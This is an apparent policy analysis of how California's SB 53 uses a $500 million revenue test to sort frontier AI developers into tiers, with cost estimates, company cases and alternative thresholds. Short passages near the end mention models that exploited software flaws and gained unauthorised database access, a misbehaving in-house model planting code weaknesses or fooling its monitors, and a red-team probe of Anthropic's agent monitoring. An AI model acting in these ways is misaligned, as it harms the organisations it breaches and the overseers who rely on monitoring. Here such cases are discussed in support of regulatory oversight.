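SB 53 does not limit revenue to sales in California, so the natural reading is that worldwide revenue counts. This reading also fits the aim of reaching "well-resourced" developers, since a developer that earns $2 billion in Europe and Asia can afford to write a framework. California's 2023 law on corporate greenhouse gas reports, SB 253, similarly applies to companies with total annual revenues above $1 billion, with doing business in the state as a separate requirement.

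The California Consumer Privacy Act has a revenue threshold worded almost the same as SB 53's, and neither text limits the count to revenue from California. Companies generally apply the privacy act's threshold to their worldwide revenue. But that threshold covers the revenue of the business itself, with no equivalent of SB 53's "together with its affiliates", so it doesn't show how to combine revenue across a corporate group.

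The California Privacy Protection Agency has dealt with revenue mainly by setting amounts and dates. In January 2025 it raised the state privacy law's revenue threshold from $25 million to $26.625 million to adjust for inflation. Its cybersecurity audit rules base each company's first deadline on its revenue for a specified year, as of the following 1 January. SB 53's $500 million threshold has no inflation adjustment, so it will fall in real terms unless the Legislature raises it.

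The act also counts revenue from every kind of business. Drafters could instead count only AI revenue, a term Anthropic's proposed federal framework refers to, but that limit would be hard to apply to companies like xAI. Social Media Today reports that X earned $1.8 billion from advertising in 2025, which leaves $1.4 billion of xAI's revenue from everything else. That remainder includes subscriptions to X and to Grok, xAI's chatbot, and some X subscriptions include access to Grok. Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*, and it is unclear whether those payments would count as AI revenue.

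"Gross" means before costs, so losses don't reduce the figure. How to count sales made through another company is less clear. Suppose a cloud company sells $100 million of access to a laboratory's model and keeps $20 million. Under US accounting rules, the laboratory records $100 million if it provides the service to the customers, and $80 million if it only supplies the cloud company. A court might say that "gross" requires the larger figure in both cases. Following the accounts is more practical, since an auditor can check them, but the act doesn't name an accounting standard.

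Sales between affiliates raise a similar problem. In the earlier example, suppose that $80 million of the laboratory's $300 million came from its parent. Adding the two companies' revenues still gives $550 million. But group accounts leave out internal sales, which bring no new money into the group. On that basis the total is $470 million, and the laboratory falls into the lighter tier.

The word "gross" favours simply adding up each company's revenue, including payments between affiliates, while "collectively" can be read as referring to the group's revenue as a whole. The second reading fits the law's purpose better, because under the first a group could cross the $500 million threshold just by increasing the billing between its own companies. A cautious developer that exceeds the threshold only under the first reading would still prepare for the heavier duties.

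Related companies often make large sales to each other. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reported that much of the revenue of xAI's holding company came from Musk's other businesses. Hindustan Times' *The Secrets Revealed in SpaceX's IPO Filing* reported that xAI paid Tesla about $731 million between the start of 2024 and February 2026. Whether SB 53 treats a sale between two of these companies as internal depends on the same unsettled question of control.

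### Run rate and the calendar-year lag

AI companies often describe their growth by run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company with $100 million of revenue in December has a run rate of $1.2 billion. If its monthly revenue had grown by about 29 per cent a month from $6 million in January, its revenue for the whole year would be only $420 million.

SB 53 counts the revenues a company "had" in the preceding calendar year, so the relevant figure is $420 million. That laboratory would be a smaller frontier developer throughout the following year. If its sales then stayed at $100 million a month, its total for that year would pass $500 million at the start of June, but the heavier duties would begin only on the next 1 January. Likewise, a large developer whose sales collapse in February remains in the heavier tier until the end of the year.

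Booked revenue can differ from cash received. If a customer pays a laboratory $12 million in December for a year's access, the laboratory would normally book only about $1 million of it as revenue that month and the rest as it provides the service.

Anthropic's early growth closely resembles this example. Its run rate was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, $2 billion by the end of March and $3 billion by the end of May, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports that the booked figures in its securities filing are much lower.

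| Calendar year | Anthropic's booked revenue | Year in which SB 53's test would use it | Result on Anthropic's own revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 2024 | Below the line |
| 2024 | $386 million | 2025 | Below the line |
| 2025 | $4,585 million | 2026 | Above the line |

If SB 53 had applied in 2025, Anthropic's own 2024 revenue would have left it $114 million short of the heavier tier. Provided it had trained a frontier model or begun to, it would have been a smaller frontier developer for all of 2025, even though it booked $1,163 million in the first six months of that year. Under the bill's earlier threshold of $100 million, it would have been in the heavier tier.

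Anthropic's result for 2025 also depends on whether Amazon or Google was an affiliate, because adding either company's revenue would have put it far above $500 million. The ownership details in the 2026 filing don't prove who had control in 2025. But in November 2024 the Competition and Markets Authority found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, a lower bar than control. The regulator had ended its review of Amazon's partnership two months earlier because the deal fell outside the size limits for UK merger control, so that decision is little evidence of whether Amazon had control.

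Under the same hypothetical, xAI would have been in the heavier tier in 2025 regardless of its own revenue. *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026) reports that SpaceX, xAI and X had a combined revenue of $14.0 billion in 2024. Two competing laboratories could therefore have had different duties because one of them shared an owner with SpaceX.

Anthropic was never in the lighter tier under the law as it took effect, because the first revenue test, in January 2026, used its 2025 revenue. Whether a year's delay matters for safety depends on what a developer's models can do during that year.

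Using the calendar year also causes practical problems. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so a Microsoft subsidiary would have to combine quarterly figures to get its parent's revenue for a calendar year. A company close to $500 million may not know its total on 1 January, when its status could change, and SB 53 gives companies no grace period for closing their accounts. Anthropic filed its prospectus without full results for a quarter that had ended 26 days earlier, and thezvi doubted that it could have prepared them to the required standard in that time.

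### A laboratory bought in the middle of a year

Suppose a laboratory with steady revenue of $80 million a year has trained a frontier model. On 1 July 2027, an unrelated company with steady revenue of $700 million a year buys the laboratory and keeps it as a subsidiary. Neither company sells to the other. The buyer is clearly an affiliate from that day, but the act leaves unclear whether the buyer's revenue from before the purchase counts.

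| Whose revenue the test counts | Total for the rest of 2027 | Total for 2028 | Heavier duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current affiliates, for the whole preceding year | $780 million | $780 million | 1 July 2027 |
| Companies that were affiliates by the end of the preceding year, for that whole year | $80 million | $780 million | 1 January 2028 |
| Companies that were affiliates in the preceding year, only from the date they became affiliates | $80 million | $430 million | 1 January 2029 |

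The first reading probably fits the text best. A developer's "affiliates" most naturally means the ones it has now, and the past tense applies to the revenue. This reading also fits the tier's purpose, because the laboratory has a well-resourced owner from the day of the purchase. The main argument against it is that "collectively" could mean the companies must have earned the money as a group. The first reading also requires a framework on the day the sale closes, though the parties usually have months to prepare one.

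Ordinary accounting rules support the third reading. When one company buys another at arm's length, the group's accounts include the acquired company's sales only from the date of purchase. But those rules exist to show investors how a group performed, while SB 53 uses revenue to identify companies that can afford heavier duties. The buyer had the full $700 million in revenue in the preceding year, regardless of what the laboratory's later accounts include.

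The purchase of xAI mostly avoids this difficulty because SpaceX and xAI already had a common controller in 2025. SpaceX's revenue for the whole year therefore counts under all three readings.

The Legislature could have prevented the problem by copying one more phrase from the California Consumer Privacy Act, which tests a business's preceding-year revenue "as of January 1 of the calendar year". With a similar date in SB 53, a purchase in July could not change a laboratory's tier until the following January. Without one, the effect of a parent selling its laboratory is also uncertain. If a wealthy parent sold its laboratory to the staff in July, the laboratory would move into the lighter tier immediately under the first reading, even if the parent had paid for all of the laboratory's models.

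## Does revenue identify the developers that pose the most risk?

When a wealthy parent sells its laboratory, the laboratory's duties may shrink even though its models are as dangerous as before. That result makes sense if the revenue test measures what a developer can afford, but much less sense if it measures danger. The cost of a large training run and the money that laboratories hold are relevant to whether revenue measures what a developer can afford. Showing that it measures danger would require some link between a company's sales and its models' capabilities, its safety practice or its record of incidents.

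### What it costs to reach 10^26 operations

Every frontier developer has been able to pay for a very large training run. A rough estimate of the cost requires a chip's speed in practice and its price per hour of use.

Nvidia's H100, a chip many laboratories have used for training, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second in a common number format. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If they reach 40 per cent of the peak, or 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a run of 10^26 operations takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million.

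| Useful operations per second per chip | Assumed rent per chip-hour | Chip-hours | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^14 | $2 | 69 million | $139 million |
| 4 × 10^14 | $3 | 69 million | $208 million |
| 10^15, for a newer chip | $4 | 28 million | $111 million |
| 10^15, for a newer chip | $2 | 28 million | $56 million |

These rents are assumptions and not market quotations, so the range matters more than any single row.

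The technical report on V3, a model the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released in December 2024, allows a check on the speed. It gives 37 billion active parameters (the weights the model uses for each piece of text) and 14.8 trillion pieces of training text. By a common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per piece of text, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek used about 2.7 million chip-hours for that stage, so each chip performed roughly 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At that speed, and at the rent of $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, reaching 10^26 operations would cost about $160 million. SB 1047 had paired the same number of operations with a broadly similar training cost of $100 million.

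These figures cover only the final run. They exclude salaries, failed runs and earlier experiments. If those tripled the total, $139 million would become $417 million. Zvi notes in *AI #190*, an issue of his newsletter, that chips can be cheaper to buy than to rent "by a large margin". But a buyer needs the money upfront. At an assumed $30,000 each, 50,000 chips would cost $1.5 billion, excluding buildings and electricity.

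A $139 million training run would take 28 per cent of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a company with $50 million couldn't pay for it out of a year's revenue. A company that crosses the compute threshold with little revenue has therefore probably received a lot of money or computing power from someone else. The hypothetical $5 million compliance cost used earlier would add less than 4 per cent to the cost of the run.

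That will change if computation keeps getting cheaper. If its price halved every two years, the $139 million run would cost about $35 million in 2030. More companies with modest backing could then afford such a run, so low revenue would be a better sign that a frontier developer is short of money.

### Four kinds of developer

Revenue easily identifies the established laboratories as well-resourced, as would almost any other financial measure. Brookings estimated that the law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. All five have revenues far above $500 million, either directly or through a parent. Zvi gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. At that rate, it takes in $500 million in under three days, and enough to pay for a $139 million training run in less than one.

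Brookings also wrote that no current model met the compute threshold, which it placed several orders of magnitude above existing training runs. That is hard to reconcile with its own count of covered companies, because a company has no duties under the act unless it has trained or started to train a frontier model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts estimated that a few models already exceeded the threshold. Carnegie's account is more believable, though it rests on estimates.

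Safe Superintelligence is a hard case for a revenue test. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in 2024. Two years later it had no product on the market and had given no public demonstration, but it was worth about $32 billion, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026). Nvidia bought a stake in July 2026. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* cites a source of The Information who put the investment at several billion dollars. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the company's total funding at $7 billion, which would pay for about 50 training runs at $139 million each.

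It is not known whether Safe Superintelligence has started a training run above 10^26 operations. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company expects its deal with Nvidia to multiply its computing power by ten within 12 months. Exame describes Sutskever as believing that AI has moved from an age of scaling to an age of research, when progress depends on new ideas. A company that believes this might never need a run that large. But Sutskever also said that he now had research worth scaling up, and the deal gives him the means to do it.

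If the company crosses the compute threshold, it would be in the lighter tier despite having raised $7 billion. Yet it is plainly "well-resourced", the act's own word for the companies that the heavier tier should cover. Globes reported in August 2026 that a product might be close, but even a successful launch late in the year would be unlikely to bring in $500 million by 31 December, and the test for 2027 uses revenue from 2026. The company's own sales would therefore probably not put it in the heavier tier before 1 January 2028. Revenue from Nvidia or Alphabet, which have both invested, would count only if one of them controlled the company.

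Zvi's newsletter reports that Nvidia is to buy Reflection, another young AI laboratory. If the sale goes through and Reflection is or becomes a frontier developer, Nvidia's revenue will put Reflection in the heavier tier. Nvidia would then have money in two laboratories that could have equally capable models but quite different duties, because it bought one and only invested in the other.

SB 53's revenue test applies only to developers of frontier models, which the law defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. DeepSeek, often cited as proof that a small company can build a powerful model, was one of the California panel's examples of what developer-level thresholds can miss. But its V3 model used about a thirtieth of 10^26 operations, and R1, which the Assembly committee's staff listed among frontier models, was V3 with further training. On those figures, neither was a frontier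 model under the law, so DeepSeek's revenue didn't matter. V3 is nearly two years old, however. A successor with three times as many active parameters and ten times as much training text would almost exactly reach the threshold, and it is unknown whether any later DeepSeek model has passed it.

DeepSeek's revenue tier may depend on a hedge fund. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese investment firm, and Liang Wenfeng founded both. If he controls both, High-Flyer's revenue counts towards DeepSeek's total. Such a firm's revenue is mostly the fees it earns, not the money it manages. A hypothetical fund that manages $10 billion and keeps a fifth of the gains would earn $600 million in a year when its investments rise by 30 per cent, but only $200 million when they rise by 10 per cent. A laboratory tied to that fund could change tiers because of share prices, with no change in its models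 or its ability to test them.

Xiaomi sells phones, household appliances and electric cars, and had revenue of about $50 billion in 2024. It also trains the MiMo family of large models, which anyone can download. It is unknown whether any of them took more than 10^26 operations to train. If one did, the income from phones and cars would put Xiaomi in the heavier tier. That is reasonable on financial grounds, since a company of that size can afford a safety team. But phone and car sales are unrelated to what the model can do, and Safe Superintelligence would owe only the lighter duties if it trained an equally capable one.

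| Developer | Money | A model above 10^26? | Tier if above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratories | Revenue in the billions, directly or through a parent | Yes for some, by outside estimates | Heavier |
| Safe Superintelligence | $7 billion raised, no product | Unknown | Lighter, unless an affiliate or later sales change it |
| DeepSeek | Unclear, and partly dependent on High-Flyer | Not V3, on its published figures; later models unknown | Depends on its own sales and those of affiliates |
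| Xiaomi | About $50 billion in revenue in 2024 | Unknown | Heavier |

Revenue more often understates a developer's resources than overstates them. A company with more than $500 million in sales can nearly always afford to assess its models, even if it makes a loss. A company with lower sales may have little money, or it may have billions in the bank. A trigger based on spending would cover most of these well-funded companies, but the accounting would be harder.

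### Published frameworks as evidence of coverage

A list of published frameworks is an imperfect guide to which companies the heavier tier covers, even though every large frontier developer must publish one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with such a document in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but also Cohere, G42, the Korean internet company Naver and the coding startup Magic.

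Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, and sixteen promised to do so at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Magic had a framework by July 2024, more than a year before SB 53 became law. Having a framework therefore doesn't prove that a company has trained a frontier model or that it has $500 million in revenue. Magic's example suggests that a startup can afford to write one, though running the promised tests may cost much more.

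The frameworks' dates and wording are better clues, and they suggest that Anthropic and xAI were preparing for SB 53. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every retrievable version of the twelve developers' frameworks. Anthropic issued a separate Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, and its clause on updates follows SB 53 almost word for word. xAI dated a new version of its framework 30 December 2025, two days before the act took effect.

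Other cases are more ambiguous, because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for companies to have a framework. In its February 2026 revision, Microsoft changed its regular discussion of improvements from every six months to at least every twelve, writing in the changelog that this was to "align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the EU code both call for a yearly review, so either could have been the reason. The change also weakened a voluntary promise to roughly the legal minimum. xAI's June 2026 version refers to "systemic risk", which is the EU's term, while California's is "catastrophic risk".

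A company without a published framework may have no frontier model, may be a smaller frontier developer, or may be breaking the law. SB 53 creates no public register of developers that would distinguish these cases.

### Safety practice and incidents

Revenue could still track danger indirectly if companies with larger sales had more capable models or took less care with them. The link to capability is plausible, because revenue helps pay for computing power and capable models attract customers. But a developer normally trains a model before earning money from it, so when a developer is growing fast, its revenue lags behind the capability of its models. If the act had applied in 2025, Anthropic's 2024 revenue would have kept it below the $500 million threshold for the whole year.

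The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that safety frameworks differ in how they define risk thresholds and how often they require evaluations. When something is wrong, some provide for deleting a model's weights, while others provide only for pausing development. These findings don't compare frameworks by company size. Zhu's data come closer because they allow a comparison between developers, but only on how openly each revises its own promises.

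Zhu compared each commitment across successive versions of a framework and checked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. On the strict measure, a change is silent if the explanation omits it or mentions it too vaguely for the reader to learn both. Across eight revisions that came with an explanation, 64 per cent of material changes were silent. The table shows the latest revision for each developer in Zhu's main results. It excludes a later, smaller Anthropic revision, which Zhu traced separately and for which the company published a marked-up copy showing every change.

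| Developer and revision | Material changes | Silent on the strict measure |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 44 | Zhu found no explanation |

Revenue doesn't explain this order. Google and Microsoft both have very large sales, yet they are at opposite ends of the group of companies that gave an explanation. xAI belongs to a group with billions of dollars in revenue, and Zhu found no explanation for any of its four revisions. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a justification when it materially modifies its framework. Zhu's count shows that being in the heavier tier doesn't guarantee good practice, but it doesn't prove a violation, because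 it covers individual commitments, while the act refers to a modification of the framework as a whole.

The comparison is limited because most of these companies are represented by only one or two revisions, and openness about changes is a small part of safety. Claude models did much of the coding under Zhu's direction, including for Anthropic's own documents, and no other person coded the material independently. The bigger problem for the revenue question is that all seven developers have large sales or a parent that does, so Zhu's figures can't show whether developers below the $500 million line are more or less careful.

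The record of incidents has the same gap. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, says that once-hypothetical risks are now documented, citing models that exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases. The documented incidents of 2026 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all involved companies with revenue far above $500 million. We would expect this if large revenue goes with dangerous models, but we would see roughly the same thing if size made no difference, because there are so few smaller frontier developers.

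Suppose there are two small companies, and each has a 50 per cent chance of a serious incident in a given year, the same as a large company. The chance that neither has one is 25 per cent. But if outsiders hear about only half of the incidents at small companies, the chance that they hear of none that year is 56 per cent. It is reasonable to think that outsiders do hear less about small companies, because large ones have more users, more staff who watch for trouble and more journalists writing about them.

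So the incidents are a good reason to put heavy duties on the largest laboratories, but they give little reason to excuse the others.

### What the state does not learn about a smaller frontier developer

The biggest gap concerns models that a company uses only in-house. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that developers increasingly use their best models for AI research and engineering. A model that had gone wrong, or that an intruder had tampered with, could plant weaknesses in the company's code or corrupt the training data for its successor. Developers can start using a model in-house long before the public sees it. Anthropic, for example, used its Mythos model widely inside the company during the later stages of development.

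Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in a September analysis that "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment" and that transparency reports cover only models that a company has released. They gave this as the reason for having large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of internal use. Smaller developers don't have to send these summaries, although the same reason applies equally to them.

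Consider a laboratory with $6 billion from investors and no sales. It finishes a frontier model in March 2027, keeps it in-house, and spends the next year using it to design and run experiments for a more powerful one. Unless a critical safety incident occurs or an employee complains, SB 53 requires the laboratory to send the state nothing in that year. The state might not even know that it had become a frontier developer. Charnock and colleagues list the kinds of information that outsiders would need to judge the risk, and the state would have no routine way to get any of it:

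- which research and engineering tasks the model does, and for how long it works without a person steering it;
- what share of the changes to the training system a human expert reviews;
- whether the company has tested if the model can fool the systems that monitor it;
- how many employees have access to the model, and what uses the company forbids.

The heavier tier doesn't guarantee answers to these questions either. Charnock and colleagues note that SB 53 doesn't specify what a developer should disclose about internal use. The summaries are confidential and cover only the assessments a developer has carried out. Still, a large developer must publish a framework that covers internal use, and the state can ask why its summaries seem to lack detail or have stopped arriving. The state has no document to start from when it questions a smaller developer.

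Outside review could make up for part of this. David Rein, who works at METR, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic had missed them despite its resources, so a young laboratory probably has undiscovered vulnerabilities too. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but a smaller developer doesn't have to disclose whether it uses any.

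SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only safety staff, so a laboratory that has never set up a safety team may have very few protected employees, or none. An ordinary research engineer who noticed something alarming would have only the general protection for reporting lawbreaking. That may not cover a report that a smaller developer is running an untested model in-house, because doing so does not break SB 53.

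The Department of Technology lacks the same information. To judge in its yearly review whether the revenue threshold is set correctly, it would need to know which smaller frontier developers exist and what they do with their models, but the act doesn't require those companies to tell it.

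## What could replace the revenue test

The Department of Technology must review the revenue test every year, even though SB 53 gives it very little information about companies below the $500 million threshold. The department mainly manages the state government's computer systems. It has no power over AI developers, so its role is to advise the Legislature.

### The yearly review

Critics of SB 1047 complained that nobody could update its thresholds as the technology changed, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). They feared that the bill would come to cover routine models while missing smaller ones that more efficient training had made dangerous. In April 2025, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) told the California panel that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete. LawAI predicted that lawmakers would leave an updating mechanism out of later bills unless somebody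 championed one.

Section 22757.14 of SB 53 requires the department to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether and how to update three definitions. The text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* sets a separate aim for each definition.

| Definition | Whom or what it should cover |
|---|---|
| Frontier model | Foundation models at the frontier of AI development |
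| Frontier developer | Developers of frontier models who are themselves at the frontier |
| Large frontier developer | Well-resourced frontier developers |

Only the Legislature can change the definitions, because late amendments removed the Attorney General's power to change them by regulation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the department's role as "guidance", and the Reason Foundation questions whether the department will persuade lawmakers. Ordinary California statutes take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass, so a recommendation made on time probably wouldn't change the law before 2028.

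The review covers only definitions. The department could recommend moving some companies into the tier with more duties, but it isn't required to consider whether smaller frontier developers should publish, for example, a shorter framework. Although "affiliate" isn't one of the three definitions under review, the department could recommend adding a date to the definition of a large frontier developer, which would settle how the law treats a laboratory bought in the middle of a year.

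The department must take five things into account:

- similar thresholds for managing catastrophic risk in international standards or federal law, guidance or regulations;
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community, government bodies and others;
- how early a person can tell, before starting to train or deploy a model, whether the definition applies, with a preference for earlier answers;
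- how complex it is to work out who or what the law covers, with a preference for simpler answers;
- whether people other than the developer can verify the answer.

The act's last three preferences closely follow the questions about timing, measurement and outside checks in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The act also broadens the measurement question to the whole task of deciding who is covered. That includes deciding whether a large investor controls a company, which can be hard even when the company's revenue is easy to measure.

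Only the first of the five considerations mentions risk, and it does so to identify which outside thresholds are relevant. None of them covers how well a definition identifies dangerous models or their developers, so the department has to rely on the aims of the three definitions and the act's general purposes to judge that.

The first consideration includes an instruction to align with any definition adopted in a federal law or regulation, as far as the act's purposes allow. There is little to align with so far. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, a recent executive order from the Trump administration leaves the compute threshold to the director of the National Security Agency. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* notes that Congress's proposals have not become law. The FRONTIER Act would provide federal definitions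 but would also displace much of SB 53.

### Where the review stands

The department's first report is not yet public. California's tracking page, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives a due date of 1 January 2027 and lists no filing.

The California Department of Technology collected comments through an online form with a separate section for each definition, and offered information sessions on how to submit them. It said it would review only comments that arrived before 1 June 2026. It said it might publish all the responses with the senders' names, but its review page doesn't show any responses.

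The form's instructions excluded confidential information, so a private laboratory could say little about its revenue or training plans. The deadline also fell before Illinois enacted its law on 6 July, and before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Nvidia bought its stake in Safe Superintelligence later that month. The department can still consider these events because the act requires it to assess recent evidence, but the comments it reviews will not cover them.

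In a separate, faster process, Newsom released recommendations on 18 November 2026 for state safety standards, independent testing of models and a power to shut down dangerous ones (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Legislators can propose bills from 7 December (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026), and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026).

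Newsom's announcement doesn't mention the revenue test. It proposes baseline standards for "all AI companies", whereas UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes them as standards for major developers. If the new duties applied only above the $500 million revenue threshold, a laboratory with billions of dollars in investment but no sales would be exempt from independent testing as well as from the framework requirement. If they applied to every frontier developer, the threshold would matter less for safety, but a poorly funded startup would face much higher costs than it does under SB 53.

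Two policy reports came out shortly before these recommendations. In the Carnegie Endowment's November report, Ziosi and colleagues say that choosing which companies to cover is one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. In their summary, they prioritize better evaluation of models, fuller information on serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates AI research, but not a new coverage threshold. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument supports the kind of duties SB 53 imposes, and it would apply equally well if the state chose the companies by their spending.

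### Four measures compared

Lawmakers could use revenue, AI spending, training compute or measured capability to decide which frontier developers owe the heavier duties. Using compute alone would mean deleting the revenue test. No official body has scored the four measures. Some of the scores below follow judgements in sources named in the text, and the rest are interpretation.

| Measure | Early determination | Simplicity | Outside verification | Fit with risk |
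|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Good | Good for one company, fair for a group | Fair | Poor |
| AI spending | Good if planned spending counts | Poor | Poor | Fair |
| Training compute alone | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair, but getting worse |
| Measured capability | Poor | Poor | Fair | Good |

A revenue test allows early determination because a company usually knows last year's sales before it starts a training run, although the company's tier can change if the run continues past New Year. A compute test also allows it because the developer plans the size of the run. A spending test can too if it counts planned spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger does. A capability test requires a model to test. A developer could run the test after training and still have an answer before release, but by then it should already have secured the weights and decided how to use the model in-house.

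Revenue is simple to measure for an independent company, because its accountants already calculate it, but a group also has to identify its affiliates. The Institute for Law & AI judged compute the best available measure for clarity and ease of measurement. Scoring compute "fair" on simplicity is more cautious than that, because developers still don't know how to count restarted runs or training data that another model generated.

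Spending is harder to count because the same engineers and chips often do several jobs. According to the Reason Foundation, Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold but sets spending minimums of $100 million over the past year and $5 million for at least one model. To apply them, a company would have to divide its costs between models and between AI and other work.

Capability tests score low on simplicity partly because of an early version of SB 1047, which covered some models trained with less compute if they had "similar general capability" to the larger ones. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called this condition "largely unintelligible" in *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) because the bill defined neither the benchmark nor the score a model had to reach. Lawmakers later dropped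 the condition.

Revenue gets only a middling score for outside verification because private companies don't have to publish their accounts. If SB 53 had applied at the start of 2025, an outsider who relied on Anthropic's run rate would have put the company in the wrong tier for its own revenue. Research budgets are even harder to check, since published accounts don't have to separate AI research from other research.

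Outsiders can estimate training compute when a developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training text, as DeepSeek did for V3, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish either figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and in President Biden's 2023 executive order rest on unverified technical assumptions.

The verification score for capability is based on *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which proposes a common minimum standard for models' cyberattack risk. It finds that third parties could verify part of the standard by testing models on standardised practice networks. They would need audit access to check a company's claims about its safeguards, such as how well it screens customers and resists attempts to get around its monitoring. A coverage rule could rely on the network tests and leave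 the safeguards to the company's framework. But outsiders could not test a model that a laboratory kept in-house unless the laboratory agreed or the law required it.

Revenue is a poor measure of risk, as the panel's warning about generic company-wide measures implies, and no evidence so far shows that frontier developers with low sales build safer models. A spending test would work somewhat better because it would cover an ambitious laboratory with no product, but Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that it could miss dangerous models built cheaply.

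Training compute will probably become a worse measure of risk. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article for the Center for Data Innovation, writes that xAI's Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10^26 operations in February 2025. She cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of companies should grow more slowly, because some will have several of those models. But if California had removed the revenue test by then, many of the companies subject to the full duties could be far behind the leaders. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace, the largest runs grow sixteenfold in two years while the threshold stays the same.

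Maldonado wants Congress to tell the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. That would address ITIF's complaint that nobody had defined the test, but the test still couldn't be applied until a company had a model.

The department would have good reason to keep the revenue test if it considered only whether a test is simple, can be applied early and can be verified by outsiders, but revenue would be the first measure to drop if it gave most weight to risk. However, the heavier tier is meant for "well-resourced" developers, and a capability test doesn't measure a company's resources. A capability test would fit better in the definition of a frontier model, which determines whether the law applies at all.

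### Combining measures

A rule that lets a company qualify through either of two tests adds companies to the heavier tier, while a rule that requires both tests removes some. Each rule below would apply only to frontier developers, and the figures are examples.

| Rule for the heavier tier | Change from SB 53 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue above $500 million or yearly AI spending above $1 billion, whichever is met first | Adds well-funded laboratories with few sales | Someone has to count AI spending |
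| Revenue above $500 million or a training run above 10^27 operations | Adds every developer with a very large run | The higher compute threshold will also go out of date |
| Revenue above $500 million or a model that the state designates as dangerous | Adds small laboratories with dangerous models | The state needs the power and skill to decide |
| Revenue above $500 million and yearly AI spending above $1 billion | Removes companies with large sales and small AI budgets | Laboratories with no sales stay in the lighter tier |

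Anthropic's 2026 framework uses the first combination, except that it counts only AI revenue. Counting spending would cause fewer problems in this combination than alone, because a company with more than $500 million in total revenue would already be in the heavier tier and would never need to calculate its AI spending. Most carmakers and retailers, whose budgets are the hardest to divide, would therefore avoid the calculation. The remaining companies would mostly be laboratories that do little except AI, so nearly all their spending would count.

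A $1 billion threshold for annual AI spending would place Safe Superintelligence in the heavier tier if it trained a frontier model and passed that amount in the relevant year. If the test counted only the preceding year's spending, a newly funded laboratory could spend its first billion under the lighter duties. Counting planned spending would prevent that. Outsiders couldn't see the budget, but large investments and chip orders often become public, so the Attorney General would have some idea which companies to ask.

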